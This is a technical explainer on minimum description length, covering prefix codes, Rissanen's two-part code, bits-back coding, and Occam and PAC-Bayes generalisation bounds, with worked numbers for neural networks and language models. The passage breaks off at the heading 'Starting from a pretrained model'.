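# Minimum description length as a generalisation guarantee and as a training regulariser

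## What are a description length, a prior and a posterior?

Minimum description length (MDL) is a principle of statistical inference for choosing among competing explanations of some data. The preferred explanation is the one that allows the shortest record of the data. *Modeling by Shortest Data Description* (Rissanen, 1978) proposed the principle for time series, where the number of digits needed to write down a sequence depends on the model assumed for it. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (Grünwald and Roos, 2019) credits that paper with the term and lists the "minimum message length" of Wallace and Boulton (1968) among MDL's precursors.

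Machine learning researchers have since used the idea in two other ways. They prove theorems that use a trained model's short description to bound how much worse the model does on new data than on its training data. They also add the description length to the quantity that training minimises, to steer training towards models with short descriptions. Both uses need vocabulary from statistics and coding theory.

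### Two risks and the gap between them

Take a classifier with weights w and a training set of n examples, all independent draws from one source. A loss function scores each prediction. The simplest is the 0–1 loss, which charges 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The *empirical risk* of w is its average loss on the training examples. The *population risk* is its expected loss on a new example from the same source. The difference is the *generalisation gap*:

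generalisation gap = population risk − empirical risk

Anyone with the training set can compute the empirical risk, but the population risk depends on a source that nobody knows. *A note on generalization bounds for losses with finite moments* (2024) therefore writes the population risk as the empirical risk plus the gap, which leaves the gap as the part that needs a theorem. (Many papers call the same difference the "generalization error".)

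For weights fixed before anyone collected the data, the empirical risk is an unbiased estimate of the population risk. This is no longer true after training, because training selects weights for how well they do on that data. Seldin (2026), in *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, compares this to choosing an archer for a competition after one trial shot each. With enough poor archers, one of them will probably hit the bullseye by luck and be chosen. Suppose 1,000 rules each guess binary labels at random, and the training set has ten examples. A given rule gets all ten right with probability 1/1,024, but the chance that at least one rule does is about 62%. That rule has an empirical risk of zero and a population risk of one half. Seldin points out that similar rules tend to get lucky on the same data, so the number of candidates is an imperfect measure of the danger,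 and description length is one attempt at a better one.

### Why every distribution is a code

Grünwald (2004), in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, treats learning as data compression, because someone who knows a regularity in the data can describe the data more briefly. Measuring the length of a description requires a code, which maps each possible message to its own string of 0s and 1s. In a *prefix code*, no codeword is the beginning of another, so messages can follow one another without separators. An example is the code a → 0, b → 10, c → 11. If the codeword for c were 01 instead, the string 010 could mean either "ab" or "ca".

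Short codewords are scarce. The codeword 0 uses up half of all binary strings, because no other codeword may then begin with 0. A two-digit codeword uses up a quarter, and a codeword of length L uses up a fraction 2^(−L). In a prefix code these shares cannot overlap, so they cannot add up to more than one. This is the *Kraft inequality*:

Σ 2^(−L(z)) ≤ 1, with the sum over all messages z

Conversely, for any whole-number lengths that satisfy the inequality, some prefix code has exactly those lengths. Any probability distribution P over the messages therefore gives a prefix code whose lengths L(z) are −log₂ P(z), rounded up. Each term 2^(−L(z)) is at most P(z), and the probabilities add up to one, so the lengths satisfy the inequality. A message with probability 1/8 gets three bits. Rounding adds less than one bit to a whole message, however long, and theorists ignore it. The lengths of any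 prefix code also define a distribution 2^(−L(z)), though its probabilities may add up to less than one. With natural logarithms the unit is the *nat*, about 1.44 bits.

We can use P as a code without believing that P generated the data. Grünwald's tutorial stresses that the source may follow some other distribution, or none. The true distribution matters only for the code's efficiency. If the messages do come from P, the code with lengths −log₂ P(z) has the smallest expected length of all codes.

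The parties must agree on the code before the data arrive, because a short description is evidence of regularity only if the code does not depend on the data. Someone who has already seen the data can assign them the codeword 1 and claim a one-bit description. Under a code fixed beforehand, at most a fraction 2^(−k) of all binary sequences of a given length can shrink by more than k bits, so the probability that a sequence of fair coin tosses shrinks by more than 20 bits is less than one in a million.

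### Rissanen's two-part code

Rissanen's first construction splits the message into two parts. The sender transmits a hypothesis H, which takes L(H) bits, and then the data D in the code that H defines, which takes L(D | H) = −log₂ P(D | H) bits. The principle is to choose the hypothesis that minimises the total length, L(H) + L(D | H).

Suppose the data are 100 binary digits, 20 of them 1s, and the receiver knows the length. The sender first uses one bit to identify which of two models follows, a fair coin or a biased one. With the fair coin, each digit takes one bit, so the whole message takes 101 bits. With the biased coin, the sender must also specify the bias, which they can do by giving the number of 1s. That number has 101 possible values, so it takes log₂ 101, or 6.7 bits. Each 1 then takes −log₂ 0.2 = 2.32 bits and each 0 takes −log₂ 0.8 = 0.32 bits, for 72.2 bits altogether. Including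 the first bit, the total is 79.9 bits, about 21 fewer than with the fair coin.

If the sequence had 48 ones instead of 20, specifying the bias would still take 6.7 bits but would reduce the second part only to 99.9 bits. The total would exceed 106 bits, so the fair coin would give a shorter description. A model that stores the whole sequence does no better than the fair coin, because it leaves nothing for the second part but needs 100 bits for the first. The two-part code guards against overfitting by counting the bits that describe the model as well as those that describe the data.

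Stating a parameter more precisely also takes more bits. The scheme above encodes the bias to the nearest hundredth, which is finer than the data warrant, since a slightly wrong bias predicts them almost as well. According to the tutorial, a grid with spacing of about 1/√n is enough, and it reduces the length of one parameter's description to ½ log₂ n bits plus a small constant, or 3.3 bits plus the constant in this example.

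The same sum applies to neural networks. When a network outputs probabilities, the length of the second part of the message is its cross-entropy loss, the usual training loss for classifiers, added up over the training set. In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) counted both parts for small recurrent networks. They wrote each weight as a fraction, so 1/10 takes fewer bits than 1,117/50,000. One task was to predict strings of a's followed by the same number of b's. A search for the smallest total selected a network that took 139 bits to describe and 1,529 bits to encode the data. A search that penalised squared weights instead selected a network that took 600 bits to describe and only 15 bits fewer to encode the data.

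L(H) is the weak point because, as Grünwald observes, the same hypothesis can be long in one code and short in another, and the crude form of the principle gives no rule for choosing between them. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) proves that there are "universal" two-part codes, whose shortest message for any data is at most a constant longer than that of any other two-part code. The constant does not grow with the data, but it can outweigh the other terms when the sample is small. Other constructions avoid a separate code for the model. One is the prequential code, which transmits labels in blocks and encodes each block with a model trained on the earlier ones.

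### Priors, posteriors and the KL divergence

A *prior* is a distribution that determines the code for a model's weights. Training may produce a distribution over weights instead of a single set, for instance a mean and a variance for each weight. This distribution is called a *posterior*. Both terms come from Bayesian statistics, but here the prior need not express anyone's belief, and the posterior need not come from Bayes' rule.

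The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* compares the two. For a posterior Q and a prior P,

KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(w) log (Q(w)/P(w)),

with an integral in place of the sum when the weights are continuous. Since −log P(w) is the length of w in the code built for P, and −log Q(w) its length in the code built for Q, the divergence is the expected extra length that one pays for encoding draws from Q with the code for P. It is zero when the distributions agree and positive otherwise. It is infinite if Q gives probability to something that P rules out.

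In the coin example, if Q is a coin with bias 0.2 and P is a fair coin, KL(Q‖P) is 0.278 bits per toss. Over 100 tosses, this gives the 27.8-bit difference between 100 and 72.2 bits. The order matters, since KL(P‖Q) is 0.322 bits per toss.

### The bits-back argument

The divergence is a difference between two code lengths. Hinton and van Camp (1993) showed in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* that it is also, by itself, the code length needed to transmit a random set of weights.

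Hinton and van Camp were trying to stop networks from overfitting when data are scarce. They tested a network that predicted the effectiveness of peptide molecules, with 521 weights and only 105 training examples. Their remedy was to keep less information in the weights than in the correct outputs. Existing schemes coded every weight to the same fine precision, which they considered very wasteful. If the network predicts equally well with a weight of 0.5 or 0.6, the later digits are not worth sending. Adding random noise to the weight can represent this imprecision. But a noisy weight seems to need a longer message than a precise one, since the sender apparently has to send a variance as well as a mean.

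In their solution, the sender knows the inputs and the correct outputs, while the receiver knows only the inputs. Both have agreed on the prior P, the learning algorithm and a very fine tolerance t for rounding weights.

1. The sender trains the network and obtains the posterior Q.
2. The sender takes a string of random bits and uses it to pick one precise value w, with the probabilities that Q prescribes. This uses up −log t − log Q(w) bits of the string.
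3. The sender transmits w in the code for P, which costs −log t − log P(w) bits.
4. The sender transmits the errors that the network with weights w makes on the training examples.
5. The receiver computes the network's outputs, corrects them, and now holds the full training set. The receiver runs the same learning algorithm and arrives at the same Q.
6. Knowing both Q and w, the receiver works out which random bits led to that choice, and so gets them back.

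The receiver also gets the random bits as an extra message, so the sender may subtract their length from the total. This leaves log Q(w) − log P(w) for the weights, which averages to KL(Q‖P) over draws from Q. The tolerance t appears in steps 2 and 3 with the same sign, so it cancels in the subtraction, and the parties can make it as fine as they like without increasing the net length.

Suppose the prior is uniform over 16 values of a weight and the posterior is uniform over four of them. The sender uses two random bits to choose one of the four values, then sends four bits to identify it among the 16. The receiver recovers the two random bits, so the net description length is 4 − 2 = 2 bits, which equals log₂(16/4).

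Honkela and Valpola (2004), in *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding*, trace bits-back coding to a 1990 paper by Wallace and credit Hinton and van Camp only with the name. They also identify the Bayesian posterior as the choice of Q that makes the whole message shortest, counting the weights and the errors together. Any other Q lengthens the message by exactly its KL divergence from the Bayesian posterior, though the argument works for every Q.

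*An Introduction to Neural Data Compression* (2022) explains that this reduction in length requires the sender to have enough other bits to send. Without a second message, the sender can make the choice with random bits, but the receiver will recover bits it has no use for. This matters to people who build compression software, but it matters little for the theory, where nobody transmits anything and only the length enters the formulas.

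### One weight in numbers

For two Gaussian distributions the divergence has a closed form. If the prior has mean m and standard deviation s, and the posterior has mean μ and standard deviation σ, then in nats

KL(Q‖P) = ln(s/σ) + (σ² − s² + (μ − m)²) / (2s²)

The logarithm increases with the weight's precision, and the squared difference increases with its distance from the prior's mean. Suppose the prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and training gives a weight a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The first term is ln 10 = 2.303 and the second is (0.01 − 1 + 0.25)/2 = −0.37, so the weight's description length is 1.93 nats, or 2.79 bits. If the network works with a standard deviation of 0.5, the description length falls to 0.44 nats, or 0.64 bits. If the standard deviation must be 0.01, it rises to 4.23 nats, or 6.10 bits.

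When the weights are independent under both the prior and the posterior, their description lengths add. A network with 521 weights like the first would take about 1,450 bits to describe, and one with the noisier weights about 330. Adding noise to the weights therefore shortens the description of the network but lengthens the description of its errors. Hinton and van Camp trained their network to minimise the sum of the two lengths.

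They also let training adjust the prior's mean and variance, called the result "a funny kind of prior", and did not count the bits needed to send the adjusted values. This omits few bits, since there are only a few such values and hundreds of weights, but it breaks the rule that the code must be fixed before seeing the data.

### Three things to describe

These definitions also apply to objects other than a network's weights. Sefidgaran, Zaidi and Krasnowski (2024) survey the alternatives in *Minimum Description Length and Generalization Guarantees for Representation Learning*. A receiver who has the inputs and the weights can compute every predicted label, so describing the weights indirectly describes those labels. Blum and Langford (2003) described the predicted labels directly, on a pool of training and test examples. This can take far fewer bits, because many weight vectors produce the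 same predictions. Sefidgaran and colleagues instead describe *representations*, the internal vectors that the first part of a network (the encoder) computes from its inputs and passes to the second part (the decoder).

The meaning of "minimum description length" changed along with the object being described. For Rissanen, and for Abudy and colleagues, it is the shortest total length of model plus data over a family of hypotheses. Sefidgaran, Zaidi and Krasnowski (2025), in *Generalization Guarantees for Representation Learning via Data-Dependent Gaussian Mixture Priors*, write MDL(Q) for the expected KL divergence from the distribution of the representations, on the training set and on a second sample of equal size, to a chosen prior Q. This definition involves no minimisation, so a poor choice of Q gives a large value. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*,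 object that a quantity of this kind does not directly measure the description length of the model. The two can differ greatly. An encoder with millions of intricate weights takes many bits to transmit, but its MDL(Q) is small if its outputs fall into a few clusters to which Q gives high probability.

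## Why does a short description limit the generalisation gap?

A short description limits the generalisation gap because few models can have one. By the Kraft inequality, at most 2^k models have codewords of k bits or fewer, and with few candidates, it is unlikely that any of them fits the training set by luck. The theorems below quantify this argument. They assume that the training examples are independent draws from one source, that new examples come from the same source, and that the loss lies between 0 and 1. They therefore do not cover Seldin's example of a language model trained on *The Wall Street Journal* and then applied to tweets.

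### The Occam bound

Take a single model h that someone chose before seeing any data. Write R(h) for its population risk and r(h) for its empirical risk. The empirical risk is an average of n independent losses, and Hoeffding's inequality limits how far such an average can fall below its expected value. Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, derives the limit in two moves. First, for any t > 0, the average of exp(tn(R(h) − r(h))) over all possible training sets is at most exp(nt²/8). Second, Markov's inequality states that a positive quantity exceeds c times its own average with probability at most 1/c. Together they give

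Pr[R(h) − r(h) > s] ≤ exp(nt²/8 − nts)

The choice t = 4s makes the right-hand side smallest, at exp(−2ns²). Setting this equal to a failure probability δ and solving for s shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R(h) ≤ r(h) + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the square root is 0.012.

This does not apply to a model that training selected. The way round the problem is to make the inequality hold for every candidate at once, so that it also holds for whichever one training selects. The union bound does this for a countable set of models. The probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities. Let P be a prior over the models, and let the inequality for model h fail with probability at most P(h)δ. The shares P(h) add up to at most one, so the probability of any failure is at most δ. Seldin calls δ a "confidence budget",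 which the prior divides among the models. Putting P(h)δ in place of δ gives the *Occam bound*. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model h satisfies

R(h) ≤ r(h) + √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

The term ln(1/P(h)) is the description length of h in nats. The prior P must not depend on the training set, because Hoeffding's inequality holds only for a failure probability chosen in advance.

In the earlier example of 1,000 rules that guess at random, a uniform prior gives each rule a description length of 6.9 nats. With ten examples and δ = 0.05, the bound on the gap is 0.70, so the lucky rule's gap of 0.5 is within it. With 1,000 examples, the bound falls to 0.07.

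The bound is more useful when some models have shorter descriptions than others, rather than all being treated alike under a uniform prior. Seldin's example is binary decision trees, which classify an input through a series of yes-or-no questions. A tree of depth d has 2^d leaves, each with a one-bit label. His prior amounts to a code that uses d + 1 bits for the depth and 2^d bits for the labels, so a tree of depth 3 takes 12 bits and a tree of depth 10 takes 1,035 bits. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the bound on the gap is 0.02 for the shallow tree and 0.19 for the deep tree. The deep tree therefore has the lower bound on expected risk only if its empirical risk is lower by more than 0.17.

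### From single models to distributions

The Occam bound is vacuous for continuous weights, because a Gaussian prior gives every exact weight vector probability zero and therefore an infinite description length. PAC-Bayes bounds avoid this as the bits-back argument does, by using a distribution Q over weights instead of a single weight vector, so that KL(Q‖P) replaces ln(1/P(h)). "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", because the bounds hold with high probability and up to a margin. They date from the late 1990s, when Shawe-Taylor and Williamson, and then McAllester, sought guarantees for Bayesian-style predictors without assuming that the prior is true (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *Recursive PAC-Bayes*).

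The bounds apply to a *randomised predictor*, which draws a fresh model from the posterior Q for every prediction. Its population risk R(Q) and empirical risk r(Q) are the averages of R(h) and r(h) over Q. The proof, which follows Seldin, also needs a measure of distance between two error rates,

kl(q‖p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

This is the KL divergence between two coins with biases q and p.

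**1. Change of measure.** For any function f of the model, and any P and Q,

E_Q[f(h)] ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln E_P[exp(f(h))]

where E_Q and E_P are averages over models from Q and P. To see why, write f(h) as ln(Q(h)/P(h)) + ln(exp(f(h)) · P(h)/Q(h)). The first term averages to KL(Q‖P) under Q. For the second, the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average (Jensen's inequality), and inside that average Q cancels and leaves an average over P. The result is also called the Donsker–Varadhan inequality. It involves no chance and holds for every Q simultaneously, including one that training produced.

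**2. A moment bound.** We choose f(h) = n · kl(r(h)‖R(h)), which is large when the empirical risk of h is misleading. For one fixed model, the average of exp(f(h)) over all training sets is modest because very misleading training sets are rare. With 0–1 loss, a model makes k errors on n examples with probability at most exp(−n · kl(k/n‖R(h))). Multiplying this bound by exp(f(h)) gives 1, so each of the n + 1 possible values of k adds at most 1 to the average, which is therefore at most n + 1. Maurer (2004) reduces the bound to 2√n with a finer calculation.

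**3. Exchange of averages: this step needs a prior that is independent of the data.** Step 2 averages over training sets for a fixed model, while step 1 needs the average over models for a fixed training set. If P is the same for every training set, the order of averaging makes no difference, so the average of E_P[exp(f(h))] over training sets is also at most 2√n.

**4. Markov's inequality.** For a given training set, E_P[exp(f(h))] is a single number. By Markov's inequality, it exceeds 2√n/δ with probability at most δ. The proof needs no union bound because it controls only this one random quantity, however many models there are.

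**5. Convexity.** Because kl is convex, kl(r(Q)‖R(Q)) is at most the average of kl(r(h)‖R(h)) over Q. Combining this with the earlier steps shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every posterior Q satisfies

kl(r(Q)‖R(Q)) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / n

Ignoring the condition in step 3 leads to false conclusions. In the example with 1,000 guessing rules and ten examples, suppose someone waits for the data and then sets both P and Q to put all their probability on the rule with the fewest errors. The KL divergence is then zero. In about 62% of training sets, some rule gets all ten examples right, and the formula would limit the population risk to 0.38 with supposed 95% confidence, even though the true risk is one half.

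If Q puts all its probability on one model, KL(Q‖P) equals ln(1/P(h)), and the bound matches the Occam bound apart from small terms. Spreading Q over several models makes the description shorter. Seldin splits the divergence into the average of ln(1/P(h)) over Q minus the entropy of Q, which measures how widely Q spreads. If 1,024 models have the same prior probability and the same empirical risk, dividing Q equally among them saves ln 1,024 = 6.9 nats, or ten bits, compared with picking one. In the bits-back scheme, the receiver gets these back as ten random bits. The training data gave no reason to prefer any of these models, so Q need not pick one, and the bound leaves out the bits that picking one would take.

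### Three forms of the bound

The inequality in step 5 is the *Seeger–Maurer* form, which Wu and colleagues describe as still one of the tightest. It bounds R(Q) only implicitly, so a user has to solve numerically for the largest value that satisfies it. *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2021) explains how it relates to the two other common forms.

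The *McAllester* form follows from Pinsker's inequality, kl(q‖p) ≥ 2(q − p)²:

R(Q) ≤ r(Q) + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n )

The *Catoni* form comes from a different choice of f and has a parameter β > 0:

R(Q) ≤ [1 − exp(−β r(Q) − (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))/n)] / (1 − exp(−β))

Suppose there are 60,000 training examples, the KL divergence is 5,000 nats and the confidence is 95% (δ = 0.05). The term ln(2√n/δ) is 9.2, which is small compared with the divergence. McAllester's form then limits the gap to √(5,009.2/120,000) = 0.204, whatever the training error. With zero training error, kl(0‖p) is −ln(1 − p), so the Seeger–Maurer form limits the population risk to 1 − exp(−5,009.2/60,000) = 0.080. The table gives the limits on population risk for three training errors.

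| Training error | McAllester | Seeger–Maurer | Catoni, β = 1 | Catoni, β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.204 | 0.080 | 0.127 | 0.084 |
| 0.10 | 0.304 | 0.263 | 0.265 | 0.335 |
| 0.40 | 0.604 | 0.603 | 0.606 | 0.761 |

McAllester's form is never tighter than the Seeger–Maurer form from which it follows. The two nearly agree when the error rates are close to one half, where Pinsker's inequality loses little. They differ greatly near zero, because an error rate close to zero varies little from sample to sample and kl takes this into account. At zero training error, the Seeger–Maurer limit shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, and McAllester's only in proportion to 1/√n. With four times as many examples and the same divergence, the Seeger–Maurer limit would be 0.021 and McAllester's would be 0.102.

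Catoni's form has no ln(2√n) term, so with the best β for the data it is slightly tighter than the Seeger–Maurer form. Foong and colleagues prove that no bound from the same general proof can be tighter on a fixed dataset. But the user has to choose β before seeing the data, because the 95% confidence holds for each β separately and picking the best one afterwards would again select partly on luck. As the table shows, a β that gives a tight bound at one training error may give a loose bound at another. Foong and colleagues give a numerical example with 30 data points in which the Seeger–Maurer form is tighter on average than Catoni's form with any single β.

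A union bound over several values of β fixes this. Trying ten values adds ln 10 = 2.3 nats, which is negligible beside 5,000. *More PAC-Bayes bounds* (2023) derives from the Seeger–Maurer type of bound a strengthened Catoni bound that holds for all values of the parameter at once, again with only a small logarithmic term added. The choice between these two forms matters mainly for small samples, because the term ln(2√n)/n is 0.08 for 30 examples and 0.0001 for 60,000.

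The usual alternative to these bounds is to hold back some examples as a test set. Foong and colleagues compared the two approaches on artificial classification tasks with 30 to 60 examples, where holding some back leaves noticeably less data for training. They optimised the priors, the learning algorithms and the form of the bound for these tasks. The PAC-Bayes bounds were competitive with a common test-set bound, but the tightest test-set bound still gave better guarantees.

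### What the bounds leave open

A model can have a small generalisation gap and a large error. If training leaves the posterior equal to the prior, the KL divergence is zero and the bound on the gap is nearly as tight as for a single model, but a network with random weights classifies no better than chance. The bound on the population risk is low only if some posterior close to the prior also fits the training data, and none of the theorems shows that one exists. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, describe this as a dilemma for learning theory. A small class of models prevents overfitting but may contain no good model, while a universal class contains a good one but prevents overfitting only if the learner's preferences among models happen to suit the problem.

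The bounds also apply to the randomised predictor, whereas people usually deploy a single network with fixed weights. One way to remove the randomness is to take a majority vote of all the models, weighted by Q. The vote can be wrong only when models with at least half the weight are wrong, so by Markov's inequality its risk is at most 2R(Q). In the example above, a limit of 0.08 becomes 0.16. In *Bound to Disagree*, Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) instead train a second, simpler model that has a good bound. With 0–1 loss, the original network can be wrong only where the simpler model is wrong or the two disagree. Measuring disagreement requires no labels, so a modest set of unlabelled examples is enough to extend the bound to the original network. They applied this method to image classifiers and to the language models DistilBERT and GPT-2.

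The theorems give only upper limits, so a large KL divergence is not evidence that a model generalises badly. The divergence depends on the prior, while the population risk does not. Two analysts with different priors can calculate divergences of 500 and 500,000 nats for the same posterior, and the predictor will still make the same errors on new data. With 60,000 examples, the second divergence would make McAllester's bound vacuous, meaning that it allows every possible error rate. Bazinet and colleagues report that bounds for deep networks are typically vacuous, impossible to compute or restricted to particular kinds of model.

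### Short in which code?

The same dependence on the prior raises a problem for the idea that simple models generalise. Ebtekar and colleagues observe that any preference can be described as a preference for simplicity, because every distribution defines a code. Before seeing the data, someone could assign a one-bit codeword to a particular decision tree of depth 10, and the Occam bound would still be valid and very tight for that tree. "Short" is well defined only once the code is fixed, and the theorems require only that the code be chosen independently of the data.

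The Occam bound can give the same guarantee for two functions that fit the observations equally well but make different predictions. Ebtekar and colleagues give an example with an unknown function from the numbers 0–18 to the same numbers, using arithmetic modulo 19, in which 0 follows 18. The learner sees that f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11, and has to predict f(0). The function f(x) = x gives 0. The function f(x) = x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 also fits all three observations, but gives 9. Most people prefer the first function, and might justify this by saying that it belongs to a small family, the 361 functions of the form ax + b. But the second belongs to a family of the same size, x³ − 4x² + ax + b. A uniform code for either family takes 8.5 bits per function, so the bound is the same for both. The second family looks contrived because Ebtekar and colleagues built it after seeing the observations,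 which violates the independence condition. But somebody could have chosen it beforehand, and the condition would then give no reason to prefer the first.

The data also give no reason to prefer one value of f(0) over another. There are 19^16 functions that agree with the three observations, and each possible value of f(0) occurs in exactly 19^15 of them. A learner with a uniform prior over all functions would therefore know no more about f(0) than before seeing the data. This is a *No Free Lunch* theorem: without some initial preference among functions, observations do not help to predict unseen cases.

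Ebtekar and colleagues argue that experience alone cannot teach us which preferences work, because learning from earlier problems is itself a learning problem. If each past problem revealed a complete function, the sequence of those functions would be one larger function that maps each problem's number to its solution. The same count then applies, and every possible solution to the next problem is consistent with the past in equally many ways. They make the same point about evolution, using imaginary creatures that each compute a fixed function and die if they give a wrong answer. If the first generation contains every function in equal numbers, those that survive three days of tests do no better than chance on the fourth.

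Their own proposal starts from *Solomonoff induction*, which predicts with a mixture of all computer programs, weighted towards shorter ones. If a program has weight w, the mixture assigns any data at least w times the probability that the program does. The mixture's total log loss (the code length of the data) therefore exceeds the program's by at most ln(1/w) nats, which is the program's description length. But that length depends on the programming language, so the problem of the code remains.

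Ebtekar and colleagues therefore give the computer access to everything the learner already has, such as programming languages, software and stored data. They call this the learner's *information vantage point*. Anything the learner can easily reach then has a short description. The text of *Hamlet* is long, but a learner with an internet connection can retrieve it with a short command. Their main theorem limits how much any rival can outperform this predictor on any sequence of data. Up to a constant, the rival's advantage in log loss is at most the information its code contains about that sequence beyond what was available from the vantage point. A second theorem shows that no short program, even a randomised one, can be expected to create such information, so a rival can do much better only if some of that information was built into it.

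This reason to favour accessible programs does not rely on past success, but it does not guarantee good predictions either. The world may be unpredictable from where the learner stands, and the claim is only that no realistic alternative would do much better. Some philosophers, among them Herrmann and Sterkenburg, dispute the standing of Solomonoff induction as an ideal. No computer can carry it out, and the theorem covers log loss but not 0–1 loss. On some sequences the predictor gets every digit wrong, while one of the rules "always 0" and "always 1" is right at least half the time.

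The theorem also concerns the total loss on a sequence, not the gap between training and population risk, so it does not tighten a PAC-Bayes bound or supply a prior that anyone can compute. The idea of a vantage point does suggest looking for such a prior in what an analyst has before the new training set arrives. The prior may draw on earlier datasets and on networks that others have trained, provided that they are independent of the new examples.

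## Why is a prior chosen without data often not enough?

Training moves a network's weights a long way from any point that someone could have named beforehand, and the KL divergence grows with the square of that distance. Suppose that the prior and the posterior are both Gaussian, with independent weights and the same standard deviation σ for every weight. The logarithm and the variance terms in the formula for one weight then cancel, and adding up the rest over all weights gives

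KL(Q‖P) = ‖μ − m‖² / (2σ²)

where ‖μ − m‖ is the straight-line distance between the two vectors of means. If the distance is 30 and σ is 0.1, the divergence is 900/0.02 = 45,000 nats. With 60,000 examples and 95% confidence, McAllester's form then limits the generalisation gap only to 0.61.

No single weight has to move far for this to happen. In a network with a million weights, a distance of 30 corresponds to a typical change of 0.03 per weight, less than a third of the standard deviation. Each weight contributes only about 0.045 nats, but together they contribute about 45,000.

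Doubling σ would cut the divergence to a quarter, but too much noise makes a network less accurate. Vashishtha (2026) measured this limit in *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes*, using MNIST, a set of 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. To keep the loss of accuracy within 3%, the noise on the weights of five multi-layer networks could have a standard deviation of at most 0.048. Against a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, that small standard deviation alone adds about 2.5 nats per weight to the divergence. The resulting bounds on the error rate ran from 148% for a network with 101,770 weights to 947% for one with 4.2 million, so all were vacuous.

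If an analyst trains a network on half of the 60,000 examples and centres the prior on the resulting weights, the distance falls from 30 to 5 and the divergence falls to 1,250 nats. Only the other 30,000 examples can then enter the bound, but the limit on the gap is still much lower, at 0.14.

### What fixed priors have achieved

A simple improvement on a prior centred at zero is to centre it on the network's random initial weights, which do not depend on the data. The divergence then measures only how far training moved the weights. Dziugaite and Roy (2017) used this prior to compute non-vacuous bounds for networks with many more weights than training examples. Dziugaite, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Data in PAC-Bayes Bounds*, tried a similar prior on an MNIST network with 837,610 weights, which they trained by minimising the bound itself. The average bound was 0.303 and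 the average test error was 0.116. Vashishtha's fully connected networks had test errors of 2–3% after ordinary training, so the fixed prior made the network worse as well as the guarantee loose. To keep the divergence small, training had to stay close to the initial weights. (Rivasplata and colleagues had reported a bound of 0.023 for a similar set-up, but Dziugaite and colleagues could not reproduce it, even after corresponding with them.)

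Another approach is to compress the trained network into a file and use the file's length in the Occam bound, with the file format as the code. Zhou and colleagues (2019) obtained non-vacuous bounds this way for networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. On MNIST, their bound on the error rate was 46%. For the Occam bound to reach even 46% there, a network with 431,080 weights and no training errors must fit in a file of less than about 37,000 bits, or under a tenth of a bit per weight.

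Lotfi and colleagues (2022) tightened such bounds by combining several ways of making networks compressible, such as rounding the weights and restricting training to a small set of directions. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks*, instead restrict the posterior by writing each m × n weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices with r columns each. This reduces the complexity term of their bound from order √(mn) to order √(r(m + n)). For a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix with r = 15, this makes the term about six times smaller.

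### Bounds for language models

Lotfi and colleagues (2024) extended compression bounds to the pretraining of language models. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, then studied models trained in the proportion that makes best use of a computing budget, about 20 tokens of text per weight. The tokens of a text are not independent draws, so they used a concentration inequality for dependent sequences in place of Hoeffding's. For slightly smoothed predictions, it limits the gap in log loss per token to

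C ln V + (Σ + √2)√C

Here C is the model's description length in nats divided by the number of training tokens (plus a small confidence term), V is the vocabulary size, and Σ measures how much the loss varies.

Finzi and colleagues rounded the weights to four bits each. At 20 tokens per weight, C is 4 × 0.693/20 = 0.139 nats for a model of any size. With a vocabulary of 50,000, the parts of the bound without Σ total about 2.0 nats per token. A model that guesses uniformly has a loss of 10.8 nats, so the bound is not vacuous, but it is far from tight. At one bit per weight, the parts without Σ would total 0.64 nats. Finzi and colleagues found that the loss varies less in larger models and that rounding harms them less, so the bound tightens with scale even though the bits per weight stay the same.

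*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) obtained shorter codes by describing the training process instead of the weights. A teacher model trains on real text, while a student model starts from agreed initial weights and trains only on text it generates itself.

1. The student generates numbered candidate batches of text, using an agreed random seed.
2. The encoder selects one candidate by a rule that gives the selected text the same distribution as text from the teacher.
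3. The message records the number of that candidate, which takes roughly KL(teacher‖student) bits.
4. The student trains on the selected batch, and the process repeats.

A receiver with the same seed can regenerate each selected batch, repeat the training and reproduce the student exactly. The message length therefore depends on how much the teacher's predictions differ from the student's during training, not on the number of weights. For compute-optimal models, the message length was close to one bit per weight, and this rate fell as the models grew. The resulting bounds for models with up to billions of weights were tighter than those from an idealised four-bit code that loses no accuracy.

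These bounds apply to the student, not to the teacher or to a model trained in the usual way. Sending the message would also be impractical, because the time needed to find a suitable candidate grows exponentially with the divergence. But a bound only requires that the code exists, and the receiver's side of this code is fixed before any data arrive.

A prior chosen without data can be enough when there are plenty of data for each weight. Language models have about 20 training tokens per weight, whereas the MNIST network with 431,080 weights has one image for every seven weights. When Qiu and colleagues trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the bound was best after about one pass and then got worse, because the message kept growing while the amount of data stayed fixed.

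With few examples, a fixed prior can fail even when nobody trains any weights. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) makes this point about choosing a written prompt for a language model. Under a uniform code, a prompt of 50 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes 576 nats. With 200 labelled examples, the Occam bound on the generalisation gap is 1.2, which is vacuous.

### Starting from a pretrained model

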